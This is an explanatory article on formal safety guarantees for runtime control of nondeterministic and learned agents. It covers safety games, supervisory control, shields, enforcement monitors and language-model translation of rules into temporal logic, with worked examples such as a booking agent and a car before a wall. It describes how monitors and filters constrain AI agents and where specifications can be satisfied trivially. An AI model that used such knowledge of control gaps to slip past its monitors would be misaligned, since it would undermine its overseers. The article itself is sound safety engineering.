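# Formal safety guarantees for runtime control of nondeterministic and learned multi-agent systems

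## What it means to guarantee safety at run time

A formal safety guarantee for a running system is a mathematical proof that the system will never enter a state its designers have marked as a failure. Designers of aircraft controls, nuclear plants and medical monitors want such proofs because a single failure can be catastrophic. The proof is harder to get when nobody can predict exactly what the system will do next, for example because a person, the weather or another machine affects it. Methods for that case come from automata theory, control engineering and AI planning. Researchers now ask whether these methods still work for groups of AI agents that learned their behaviour from data and could face far too many situations to list.

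### A cat, a mouse and some doors

The basic objects all turn up in a toy problem from Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a survey for control engineers. A cat and a mouse live in a house with five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each door admits only one of the two animals, and nearly all the doors work in one direction only. A control system can open and shut every door except one: the cat can always pass between rooms 1 and 3, either way. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4, and they must never be in the same room. (The animals could stand for driverless vehicles in a factory, Ramadge and Wonham add.)

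A *state* describes everything about the situation at one moment that matters to the problem. Here two room numbers are enough, so there are 25 states. An *action* is one setting of the doors, and the *controller* is whatever chooses the actions while the system runs. An action does not determine the next state. With two doors open, the cat may walk through one, the mouse may walk through the other, or both may stay asleep. A *nondeterministic automaton* is a model made of states and transitions in which one action may lead to any of several next states. It assigns no probabilities to them, because a guarantee has to hold for unlikely moves as well as likely ones.

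Five of the 25 states are *failure states*, in which both animals are in one room. Two more are *losing states*, from which no controller can guarantee that failure is avoided. In these, the cat is in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, or the other way round. At any moment the cat can go through the door that never shuts, and opening a door for the mouse does not make the mouse leave. From the remaining 18 states, a controller can keep the animals apart forever, for example by shutting every door it can. Those 18 states form the *safe region*, the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does.

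Shutting every door is a poor way to keep pets. Ramadge and Wonham ask for as much freedom of movement as possible, and they also require that both animals can always get back to where they started. Their solution, written out state by state, has six rows:

| Cat in room | Mouse in room | Doors the controller opens | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | cat's door to 0, mouse's door to 3 | cat moves to 0, or mouse moves to 3 |
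| 0 | 4 | cat's doors to 1 and 3 | cat moves to 1 or 3 |
| 1 | 4 | cat's door to 2 | cat moves to 2, or to 3 by the door that never shuts |
| 3 | 4 | none | cat moves to 1 by the door that never shuts |
| 2 | 3 | mouse's door to 0 | mouse moves to 0 |
| 2 | 0 | mouse's door to 4 | mouse moves to 4 |

A table like this, which gives an action for every state the system can reach by following it, is a *reaction plan*. In the second row, the mouse's door out of room 4 stays shut because of the return requirement. Opening it would not make a collision unavoidable, but it could put the mouse in room 3 while the cat is in room 0. From then on, the only safe course would be to shut both of them in permanently, so neither would get home. If avoiding collisions were the only aim, a *maximally permissive* controller, which forbids an action only where allowing it could make failure unavoidable, would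 open the door.

### Safety and liveness

"The cat and the mouse never share a room" is a *safety property* because it requires that something bad never happens. Every violation of a safety property shows in a finite stretch of behaviour. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite stretch can show that it has been violated. "The cat eventually returns to room 2" is a liveness property, and no setting of the doors can guarantee it, because the cat may wander between rooms 1 and 3 forever. Ramadge and Wonham's return requirement is weaker, since it requires only that the animals always have a possible way home, even if they never take it.

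Safety alone is easy to satisfy. Finkbeiner's lecture notes, *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, give the example of an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication bus between two clients. The arbiter must never grant the bus to both clients at once (safety), and it must eventually answer every request with a grant (liveness). A circuit that never grants anything meets the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement. As Finkbeiner points out, a circuit that ignores requests and alternates grants between the clients meets both, because neither requirement forbids granting the bus to a client that hasn't requested it.

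Work on runtime guarantees concentrates on safety partly because a safety violation has a first moment, so a mechanism that monitors the system can in principle intervene just before it. Safety strategies are also easier to compute. Finding a strategy that keeps the system inside a set of safe states takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves, while liveness requirements can make the computation take much longer.

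### The general form of a guarantee

The guarantees in this field share a skeleton: for all behaviours of the model *M* that satisfy the assumptions *A*, the controlled system never enters the failure set *F*. In symbols, with $C$ for the controller, $M \parallel C$ for the model with the controller running in it, $\rho$ for one complete run and $\rho_t$ for the state at step $t$:

$$\forall \rho \in \mathrm{Runs}(M \parallel C):\quad \rho \models A \;\Rightarrow\; \forall t\;\; \rho_t \notin F$$

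For the cat and the mouse, *M* is the plan of the house with its 25 states, and *F* is the five states in which the animals share a room. *A* includes the easily overlooked assumptions that the animals move one at a time and that the controller sees where both of them are and resets the doors before the next move. If both animals go through their open doors at the same instant, starting from the first row of the table, the cat ends up in room 0 and the mouse in room 3, and the table has no row for that state. The theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the house because the animals did not move one at a time.

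So "provably safe" is always a claim about *M* and *A*, never directly about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees of this form for AI systems in general. In its definition, the proof comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and it holds relative to the world model.

In *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) concede that their system's guarantees are "only as good as its environment model" but argue that such conditional guarantees are still worth having. Their example is vital data that has to cross a network. An engineer can send it once and hope it arrives intact, or use a protocol that provably corrects every known type of error. Unknown types of error may exist, but they are no reason to leave the known ones uncorrected. This seems to me a good argument for preferring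 the guaranteed protocol, but not for ignoring the unknown errors afterwards. Musliner and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that reserves capacity for the worst case leaves much of it idle when the worst case does not occur.

A guarantee can be worthless if *M* omits a behaviour of the real system, so the usual precaution is to use an *over-approximation*, a model that includes every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. A proof about such a model also holds for the real system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends over-approximation where feasible, and adds that the model need not be a complete picture of the world. However, too many extra behaviours can make a guarantee impossible to obtain. If the model allows any door in the house to fail to shut at any time, for example, the starting state is itself a losing state, and no controller can guarantee safety from there.

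Safety guarantees can also take weaker forms. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) counts a system as guaranteed safe by design if it meets its specification with a guaranteed probability, and allows guarantees that cover only some of a system's modules.

### Construct, filter or verify

The table for the cat and the mouse came from *constructing* a safe controller from scratch. An algorithm takes the model and the failure states, computes the safe region, and either returns a controller or reports that none exists. The second result exposes an impossible specification before anyone builds anything. In his slides *Synthesis of Designs* (2006), the computer scientist Amir Pnueli explained the appeal of this approach by asking why anyone should verify a program if a machine can produce one that is correct by construction. Construction is possible when the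 model is explicit and small enough to compute with, and the designer is free to replace the existing controller.

*Filtering* leaves the existing controller in place and checks each action before it takes effect. A *shield* is a filter that lets safe actions through and blocks or replaces the others. The designer needs a model good enough to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, and a point at which to intervene, but does not need to know how the controller chooses actions. Blocking alone is not enough when the system must act to stay safe. The robot arm in Musliner and colleagues' running example has to press a button within a limited time after a warning light comes on. A filter for such a system needs a safe action to substitute, or a *fallback controller*, a simple, verified controller that takes over when the main one would leave the safe region.

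*Verifying* means checking a finished controller against the model, which yields a proof or a counterexample. This can take far less computation than constructing one. For specifications in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for statements about what happens over time, Finkbeiner reports that checking a finished system takes polynomial memory, while constructing one can take doubly exponential time. But the controller has to be in a form that a tool can analyse, and a proof no longer applies once somebody changes the code. If the check fails, it does not supply a better controller.

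### Where the methods came from

Alonzo Church posed the construction problem for circuits at a summer institute in 1957, in a paper published as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960), and he spoke on *Logic, arithmetic, and automata* (1963) at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962. (Histories disagree on the date of the problem, and Pnueli's slides give 1965.) The problem is to find an algorithm that takes a logical description of how outputs should relate to inputs over an endless run, and either produces a circuit that satisfies it or shows that none exists. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber proved in 1969 that such an algorithm exists. They treated the problem as a game in which one player picks the inputs and the other picks the outputs, and the second player wins if the whole infinite exchange satisfies the description.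 A winning strategy for the second player is a correct circuit, and finite memory is enough to play it. This game gives the phrase "whatever the environment does" its exact meaning. The algorithm was far too slow to be practical, and after 1969 the field mostly confined itself to finite-state systems, as *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) recounts.

In control engineering, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control in the early 1980s and published the main paper, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, in 1987. They split events into those a supervisor can prevent and those it cannot, such as a machine breaking down. Their central result is that among all the behaviours a supervisor can enforce within given limits, there is a single largest one, so the most permissive control is well defined. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory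 control of discrete-event systems*, recall that the reception ranged from indifference to hostility. One anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal accepted the paper. The size of the models has been an obstacle ever since, as ten machines with five states each give a model with about ten million states.

The word "nondeterministic" can be misleading here. Ramadge and Wonham's abstract describes their processes as "possibly nondeterministic", but *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (2014) describes their method as one for deterministic models. In the standard version, each event has one result, and the uncertainty is over which event occurs. The cat's walk from room 0 to room 1 always ends in room 1, but the controller cannot know whether the cat will take it. When a single event can end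 in several states, deleting unwanted transitions from the model is no longer an adequate way to build a controller.

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, restated Church's problem in temporal logic. This reduced the running time needed to solve it from astronomical to doubly exponential in the length of the specification, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. They also found that the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always answers, when the solution must consist of even two independent processes that see different things, a result that bears directly on multi-agent systems. Their line of work, *reactive synthesis*, also differs from supervisory control in how it treats time. In Church's game the players take turns. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025)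 describes supervisory control as having no turns, and whenever both the controller and the environment could act, the environment may always act first.

Classical AI planners searched for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and most assumed that the agent was the only source of change in the world. Engineers who needed robots to cope with a changing world hand-built reactive systems, which responded quickly to sensor readings but came with no proofs about their behavior. By the early 1990s, "reaction planners" could derive such responses automatically from a description of the goals, the environment and the available actions. Musliner and colleagues argued that there was still no proof that the responses would come soon enough, and they built their planner CIRCA to provide it.

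### What changes when the agents learn

Each of these traditions relies on a model that can be written down, and verification also needs a controller that can be analysed. A learned agent undermines the second condition first. Its *policy*, the rule that maps the agent's observations to an action or a distribution over actions, is a neural network with parameters set by training, so it has no table of rules to check one by one.

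The next difficulty is the number of joint states. An agent described by twenty yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and five such agents together have about 10^30, too many for any algorithm to visit one by one. The agents also change, because developers retrain them and some keep learning in use, and a proof about one version of a network does not carry over to the next.

One response is to learn the model as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for agents that refine a predictive model of their surroundings while building a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can work on. This is a vision, and the results cited in the paper so far supply separate pieces of it, such as learned models whose abstraction error can be measured. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that predictive accuracy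 alone does not establish safety, because errors anywhere from the sensors to the feedback loop can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. A guarantee must also cover all behaviours, and a model with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong about a rare transition that ends in failure.

Filtering looks like the most promising approach, because the proof covers only the filter and the model and so still holds after the agent behind the filter is retrained. This advantage is smaller with several learned agents, because any agent the filter doesn't control becomes part of *M*. A model that allows those agents every physically possible move stays valid however they are retrained, but the safe region may be empty, as it was in the house where any door might fail. Assuming that the agents behave sensibly makes the safe region larger, but the guarantee then depends on an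 assumption about networks that nobody can interpret.

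## Modelling the system and stating its failure states

Writing the model that a guarantee depends on takes five steps. The example is a software agent that manages one airline booking under the office rule "check before cancelling".

1. *Choose the state variables.* A fact belongs in the state if it affects what can happen next or what counts as a failure. For the booking, one variable will do to start with: active or cancelled.
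2. *List the actions.* The agent can check the booking, cancel it or wait.
3. *Separate controllable from uncontrollable events.* This is Ramadge and Wonham's division between events that a controller can prevent and events that it cannot. The agent's own commands are controllable. The airline's replies are uncontrollable, and so are the changes that the customer makes on the airline's website.
4. *Write down every possible outcome of each action.* A check brings back a report or times out. A cancel command goes through, or has no effect because the airline's system is down. While the booking is active, the customer may change it.
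5. *Mark the failure states.*

Much of the nondeterminism comes from variables the designer left out. This model has no variable for the state of the airline's servers, so it allows a command either to go through or to fail. Leaving out a variable is a legitimate way to keep a model small, as long as the model allows every outcome that any value of that variable could produce. In supervisory control, each event has one result, but an action with several outcomes can still be modelled by making the command a controllable event and each outcome an uncontrollable event that may follow it.

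Synthesis tools rely on the designer to classify events correctly as controllable or uncontrollable. In MTSA, the designer lists the controllable events by name. In the example on its manual page, *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, event *a* is always followed by event *b*, a rule forbids *b*, and only *a* is listed as controllable. The controller may not block uncontrollable events, so it must prevent *b* by blocking *a*. The tool cannot check whether the controller can really block the events on the list. If a designer listed the customer's changes as controllable, the tool could return a controller that provably prevents them in the model but has no effect on the customer.

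### From a rule about sequences to states to avoid

Marking the failure states is awkward for the booking, because neither "active" nor "cancelled" is a failure in itself. Whether a cancellation breaks the rule depends on what happened earlier. Stated precisely, the rule is that the airline never carries out a cancellation unless the agent has received a report on the booking, and has received it since the customer last changed anything. In linear temporal logic:

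$$(\lnot \mathit{cancel}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{report}) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}\,\big(\mathit{change} \to (\lnot \mathit{cancel}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{report})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", and $p\ \mathbf{W}\ q$ means that $p$ holds until $q$ does, or forever if $q$ never does.

This is a safety property, so every violation has a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning whose every continuation also violates the property. An automaton can recognise the bad prefixes. It starts in the state *unchecked*, moves to *checked* when a report arrives, and returns to *unchecked* when the customer changes the booking. A cancellation violates the property only in *unchecked*, where it sends the automaton to *violated*, a state it never leaves.

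The *product* of the model and the automaton runs the two side by side. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$ of a model state and an automaton state. If action $a$ can take the model from $s$ to $s'$ while event $e$ occurs, and $\delta(q,e)$ is the automaton's next state after $e$, then the product has the transition

$$(s,q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (s',\, \delta(q,e))$$

The automaton never has a choice of next state, so it adds no uncertainty. Of the six possible pairs, the system can reach four:

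| Booking | Automaton | If the agent checks | If the agent cancels | If the customer makes a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | unchecked | active, checked; or no effect | cancelled, violated; or no effect | no effect |
| active | checked | no effect | cancelled, checked; or no effect | active, unchecked |
| cancelled | checked | – | – | – |
| cancelled | violated | – | – | – |

The last row is the failure state. The rule about sequences now only requires avoiding that state, which is the same kind of problem as keeping the cat away from the mouse. The controller can solve it by refusing to cancel an unchecked booking. The two cancelled bookings look identical to the airline, and only the automaton's state shows whether a booking was checked before it was cancelled.

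This memory makes the model bigger. Ten rules like this one can multiply the number of non-failure states by 2^10, or 1,024. Some safety rules need more memory than any finite automaton has. For example, "never issue more refunds than payments" requires a count with no upper limit, so the designer has to cap the count.

### Too many outcomes, or too few

The table depends on an unstated assumption that nothing happens between the agent's cancel command and the airline's response. If the customer can change the booking in that interval, a cancel command for a checked booking can also end in the failure state, because the airline may cancel a version that nobody has checked.

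If this race can happen and the model omits it, the guarantee is void, as in the house example, when both animals moved at once. Monitoring the running system for events missing from the model can help, as a later section on judging guarantees explains, but it cannot repair the proof.

Now suppose the designer includes the race, although the airline's software in fact rules it out. The proof still holds, as for any over-approximation, because every run of the real system $R$ under the controller $C$ is also a run of the model $M$:

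$$\mathrm{Runs}(R \parallel C) \subseteq \mathrm{Runs}(M \parallel C)$$

In this model no cancel command is ever safe, so the only safe agent is one that never cancels anything. The designer can restore some of the controller's freedom by showing that the race cannot happen, or by changing the system, for example by having the airline lock a booking from the check until the cancellation.

A model can safely over-approximate only the moves that the controller does not choose. If the model includes a lock command that the airline doesn't offer, the controller may rely on it and fail. A designer who is unsure whether a move is possible should include it if it belongs to the environment and omit it if it belongs to the controller.

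### What a monitor can enforce

The rule's automaton can also run without a system model, as a monitor that follows events and intervenes before a forbidden one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and can intervene only by halting the program. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

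The monitor observes only the past of a single run, so it cannot enforce a requirement that compares runs. For instance, whether a program leaks a secret through its outputs depends on what the outputs would have been with a different secret. Because halting is final, the monitor must also wait until a violation is certain, or it might halt a run that would have turned out acceptable. Safety properties are the requirements for which every violation becomes certain after finitely many steps.

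A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties, because it must be able to stop the event that would violate them, and it cannot stop the customer's actions or the passage of time. In the manual's example, a monitor that waits for *b* acts too late. It would have to stop *a*, and determining this requires a model of the system. Working out how early a controller must act requires solving a game on the product, which the next section covers.

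In *Edit Automata* (2005), Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker examined what more a monitor can enforce if it can also suppress actions or insert new ones. They modelled the monitor as transforming the sequence of actions a program attempts into the sequence that takes effect. The output must always satisfy the requirement, and if the input already satisfies it, the output must have the same meaning as the input. Without the second condition, a monitor that blocked every action would count as enforcing most requirements.

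A halting monitor can already enforce "check before cancelling", but it ends the session at the first unchecked cancellation. A suppressing monitor keeps the session going by dropping the command, and an inserting monitor does so by running the missing check before it releases the command.

The gain is larger for a rule like "every charge comes with a receipt". A charge with no receipt is not yet a definite violation, since the receipt may follow. A halting monitor must either let the charge through, at the risk that no receipt follows, or stop a transaction that may be legitimate. A monitor with both powers can withhold the charge until the agent issues the receipt, then release the two together. In later work, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker called the properties that such monitors can enforce *infinite renewal properties*. Roughly, an endless run satisfies such a property exactly if the run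 so far satisfies it at infinitely many points. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

Withholding an action works only if the agent can continue without its result. For example, a monitor can delay a payment, but not a database query whose answer the agent needs for its next step. A monitor can insert an action only if it has the means and authority to perform it.

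### How reliable are the translations?

The booking rule requires a report but does not require it to be favourable, so an agent that learns from the report that the fare is non-refundable may still cancel. No proof will reveal this gap, because verifiers compare a system with its formal specification, not with what the rule's author intended.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs in which a description does not match its formal contract, written for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. By design, the verifier passes the code in all 182 pairs.

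People increasingly use language models for this translation. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations into a planning language described the same task as the original text. They rate the certainty of this evidence "Very Low", partly because it comes from a single benchmark.

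The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The planning language, PDDL, describes a task in two files, the first defining the actions and their effects and the second giving the starting situation and the goal. Each model received the first file and an English description of the task, and had to write the second. The benchmark has 145,918 such tasks, generated from templates in three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. To score an answer, a program converts it and the reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds whatever the goal implies but does not state, and checks whether the graphs match.

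GPT-4o, given no examples, wrote files that a parser accepted in 96.1 per cent of cases and a planner could solve in 94.4 per cent, but only 24.8 per cent were correct. The 34.2 per cent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after Zuo and colleagues had trained it on the task. The range of 24.8 to 34.2 per cent therefore combines two results, from the best models with and without extra training. Many errors came from declaring object types that the action file did not use, rather than from misunderstanding the task, and accuracy rose sharply when the scoring ignored types. No model had to write a safety rule or the outcomes of an action, the two tasks that matter most here.

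Newer models score higher. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models about 60 *Planetarium* tasks and up to two chances to repair each answer. GPT-5.5 got 93 per cent right, or 98 per cent with a worked example. Opus 4.7 got all 60 right either way, although that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 5 per cent. Repair contributed little, since both models scored at least 93 per cent on the first attempt. On tasks that involve durations and quantities, the two models reproduced the reference file in only 7 to 25 per cent of cases. As Rosa and colleagues stress, a file can differ from the reference and still be right, so the mismatches are not necessarily errors.

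The evidence on rules about sequences is closer to the booking example, and it is mixed:

- *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results for current models on most of its requirements. On one requirement, however, models often wrote the if-then the wrong way round. The same slip in the booking rule would turn "if the airline cancels, a report came first" into "if a report comes, a cancellation follows", which permits unchecked cancellations.
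- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialised translator whose formulas were well-formed in 93.7 per cent of cases and equivalent to the intended ones in 27.8 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by now, managed about 15 per cent with examples.
- *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. With the best of four prompting strategies, 8.6 per cent of attempts passed the model checker. The other three scored zero, but file and module errors account for the zeros, so they are weak evidence about the models.

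Together, the results give reason to distrust any single translation, especially in a less familiar notation, because a wrong formula usually looks as tidy as a correct one. But they no longer support the claim that language models get most translations wrong.

### Checking a specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Showing the user the formula works badly, however. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether given temporal-logic specifications would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and when a specification allowed the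 team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Rewriting the formulas as English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

Concrete cases seem easier to judge. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The equivalent for the booking is a set of test traces. The rule should accept "report, cancel" and reject both "cancel" and "report, change, cancel". A user who saw "unfavourable report, cancel" among the accepted traces would probably spot the gap at once.

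The traces a specification should reject matter most, because a rule that permits everything passes every test of what it should allow. Lahiri recommends measuring how many deliberately corrupted examples a specification rejects. Expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to one specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share, but an automated test of this kind showed that returning an empty list always satisfied it.

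Language models can write the tests too. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, found that GPT-5's test cases exposed many wrong specifications written by people, though only for structural requirements on simple models, not for rules about sequences. The pipeline in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) also uses cases that a specification should reject. If the language model judges that the specification rejects such a case, the pipeline accepts the judgement without a proof, because proving rejection can be harder. Such judgements need some caution, since the verdicts of Rosa and colleagues' language-model critic matched a manual audit in 13 of 24 cases.

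Another remedy is to find the part of the formula that expresses each clause of the requirement, and then check that each part of the formula matches a clause. Amster and colleagues automate a related comparison for whole specifications. One model translates the formal text back into English without access to the original requirement, and a second model compares the two English versions. Averaged over faithful and defective specifications, the method judged 88 to 93 per cent correctly, depending on the formal language, against 80 to 84 per cent for a single model given both texts. It still missed about one defect in nine for theorem statements in the proof language Lean. In a variant where the second model was also given the formal text, the advantage over a single model with the same checklist nearly vanished when the strongest model was the judge.

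Comparing a formal specification with the written requirement cannot reveal anything the requirement omits. For example, "check before cancelling" omits the result of the check, so a faithful translation omits it too, and a clause-by-clause review will find nothing missing.

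## Computing the safe states and the reaction plan

The booking agent can avoid failure at the last moment because it takes the forbidden step itself. Other systems have to act earlier. For example, a fast car close to a wall may already be unable to brake in time. To find the states where the controller can no longer prevent failure, an algorithm treats the system as a game between the controller and its environment and works backwards from failure.

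### The safety game

The game has a finite set of states $S$, some of which form the failure set $F$. In each state $s$ the controller has a set of actions $A(s)$, and each action $a$ may lead to any state in a non-empty set $T(s,a)$. The controller picks an action, then the environment picks the next state from $T(s,a)$, knowing what the controller chose. The environment wins if the game ever enters $F$, and the controller wins if the game goes on forever without entering it.

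The environment doesn't have to be hostile. A controller that wins against an opponent who always picks the worst outcome also wins against a wet road that picks outcomes in any other way. (A later section adds probabilities.)

A state without any actions counts as lost, even if the system has finished its work there. Schmalz and Jain (2026) avoid this in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* by giving every such final state an action that leads back to itself.

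### Deleting states in rounds

The algorithm starts with all the states that are not failures and repeatedly deletes those in which the controller has no good action:

$$W_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{some } a \in A(s) \text{ has } T(s,a) \subseteq W_k \,\}$$

A state survives a round if it has at least one action whose outcomes are all still in the set. The set can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round deletes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is a *fixed point*, since further rounds leave it unchanged.

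$W$ is exactly the safe region. From any state in $W$, the controller can choose an action whose every outcome is also in $W$. It can do the same from whichever outcome occurs, so it never reaches a failure state.

The environment can force a failure within $k$ moves from any state deleted in round $k$. If $k = 1$, every action has an outcome in $F$, and the environment picks it. If $k$ is larger, every action has an outcome that is either in $F$ or was deleted in an earlier round. If the environment always picks such an outcome, the round number falls with each move until the game reaches $F$.

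The proof also shows that from every state one of the two players has a winning strategy. So if the controller cannot win, the environment has a single strategy that beats every possible controller. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina (2018) note in *Fully Observable Non-deterministic Planning as Assumption-Based Reactive Synthesis* that the same result holds for a much wider class of games.

### A car in front of a wall

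A car is $d$ cells from a wall, with $d$ between 0 and 5, and moves at a speed $v$ between 0 and 3. In each turn the controller chooses one of three actions:

- accelerate, which adds 1 to the speed
- coast, which leaves the speed as it is
- brake, which takes off 1 or 2, and the environment chooses which.

The speed stays in the range 0 to 3. The car then moves forward by its new speed, and it crashes if $d$ falls below 0. This gives 24 states $(d,v)$ that are not failures.

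The first round deletes the states $(0,2)$, $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$. At $(0,2)$ the car is touching the wall, and if braking reduces its speed by only 1, it still moves one cell too far. Coasting or accelerating would take it even farther. At $(0,3)$ and $(1,3)$, weak braking leaves a speed of 2, but the car has at most one cell left.

Round two deletes $(2,3)$ because coasting or accelerating from there causes a crash, and weak braking leads to $(0,2)$, which is no longer in the set. In round three, every remaining state has a good action, so the algorithm stops. The safe region has 20 states, and the four deleted states are the losing ones.

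This is how the actions turn out in three of the safe states:

| State $(d,v)$ | Accelerate | Coast | Brake | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | (0,3), losing | (1,2), safe | (2,1) or (3,0), both safe | coast, brake |
| (2,2) | crash | (0,2), losing | (1,1) or (2,0), both safe | brake |
| (3,3) | (0,3), losing | (0,3), losing | (1,2) or (2,1), both safe | brake |

Coasting at $(2,2)$ shows why the computation is necessary. The car doesn't crash in that turn, so a filter that checked only one move ahead would allow it. But the car is then at $(0,2)$, where no action is safe.

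Simple arithmetic gives the same answer in an example this small. With the weakest braking, a car at speed $v$ covers $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1$ cells before it stops, so a state is safe exactly when $d \ge v(v-1)/2$. The algorithm doesn't require such a formula, and most systems have no known one.

### The same computation as value iteration

Planners often write the computation with numbers instead of sets. Let $V(s)$ be 1 for failure states and 0 for all others at the start. Then, for every state that is not a failure, repeat the update

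$$V(s) \leftarrow \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{s' \in T(s,a)} V(s')$$

The environment maximizes the value, and the controller minimizes it. If each round updates all states at once, $V$ is 0 exactly on $W_k$ after $k$ rounds. Once the values stop changing, the controller can stay safe from any state with value 0 by always choosing an action that attains the minimum.

The starting values matter because the equation has more than one solution. Setting $V$ to 1 everywhere also satisfies it, just as the empty set is a fixed point of the deletion rule. Starting from 0 on all non-failure states gives the smallest solution, which corresponds to the largest set of safe states.

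A direct implementation rechecks every transition in each round, so its running time can grow with the number of states times the number of transitions. Schmalz and Jain describe a version, adapted from earlier work on games, that takes time proportional to the number of transitions alone. It keeps a list of states known to be bad, starting with only the failures. For each state on the list, it looks up the actions that may lead there and crosses them out. When it crosses out a state's last remaining action, it adds that state to the list.

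In the car example, $(0,2)$ rules out accelerating at $(2,1)$, coasting at $(2,2)$ and braking at $(2,3)$. Braking was the last action left at $(2,3)$, so $(2,3)$ joins the list. Adding $(2,3)$ rules out accelerating at $(5,2)$, and both accelerating and coasting at $(5,3)$. Those two states still have other actions, so the process ends.

Linear time doesn't help if the graph is too large to store. On benchmarks with up to 80 integer variables, the method ran out of memory while still listing the failure states. A later section covers searches that don't need to list every failure state.

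### From safe states to a controller

Once $W$ is known, the maximally permissive controller takes one more line. In each safe state it allows every action that cannot lead out of $W$:

$$C(s) = \{\, a \in A(s) : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

For the car, the whole controller fits into a small table:

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | any action | any action | coast, brake | brake |
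| 1 or 2 | any action | coast, brake | brake | losing |
| 0 | coast, brake | brake | losing | losing |

No safe controller can allow an action that is not in the table. If a controller allows an action with an outcome outside $W$, the environment can pick that outcome and then force a crash. Allowing every action in the table is safe, because each one keeps the car in $W$ and the next decision starts from there. There is a single most permissive safe controller because the safety of an action depends only on the current state, not on the controller's past or planned actions.

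In general, a liveness requirement has no most permissive controller. Suppose the car starts at $(5,0)$ and must eventually reach the wall. A controller may let it stand still for up to ten turns before it sets off, or up to eleven, or up to any other fixed number. Each increase makes the controller more permissive, but removing the limit would allow the car to stand still forever, which violates the requirement. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) makes the same argument with a small system that may alternate between two states any finite number of times before it reaches its target.

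To get a reaction plan, the designer picks one allowed action for each state and keeps only the states that the car can then reach. Say that the car should accelerate if that is allowed, otherwise coast if that is allowed, and otherwise brake. Starting from $(5,0)$, this gives a plan with seven rows:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | accelerate | (4,1) |
| (4,1) | accelerate | (2,2) |
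| (2,2) | brake | (1,1) or (2,0) |
| (2,0) | accelerate | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | coast | (0,1) |
| (0,1) | brake | (0,0) |
| (0,0) | coast | (0,0) |

The car stops at the wall after five moves, or after six if the brakes grip hard at $(2,2)$. The other 13 safe states need no rows in the reaction plan, as long as the model is right. If a gust of wind pushed the car into one of them, the plan would have no action for that state, but the maximally permissive controller would. The plan also depends on the car's computer looking up each action in time. The next section covers deadlines.

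A much shorter plan for the same starting state, with only one row, is to coast at $(5,0)$ forever. This plan is safe, like the arbiter that never grants the bus, so a safety specification gives an algorithm no basis for choosing the seven-row plan instead.

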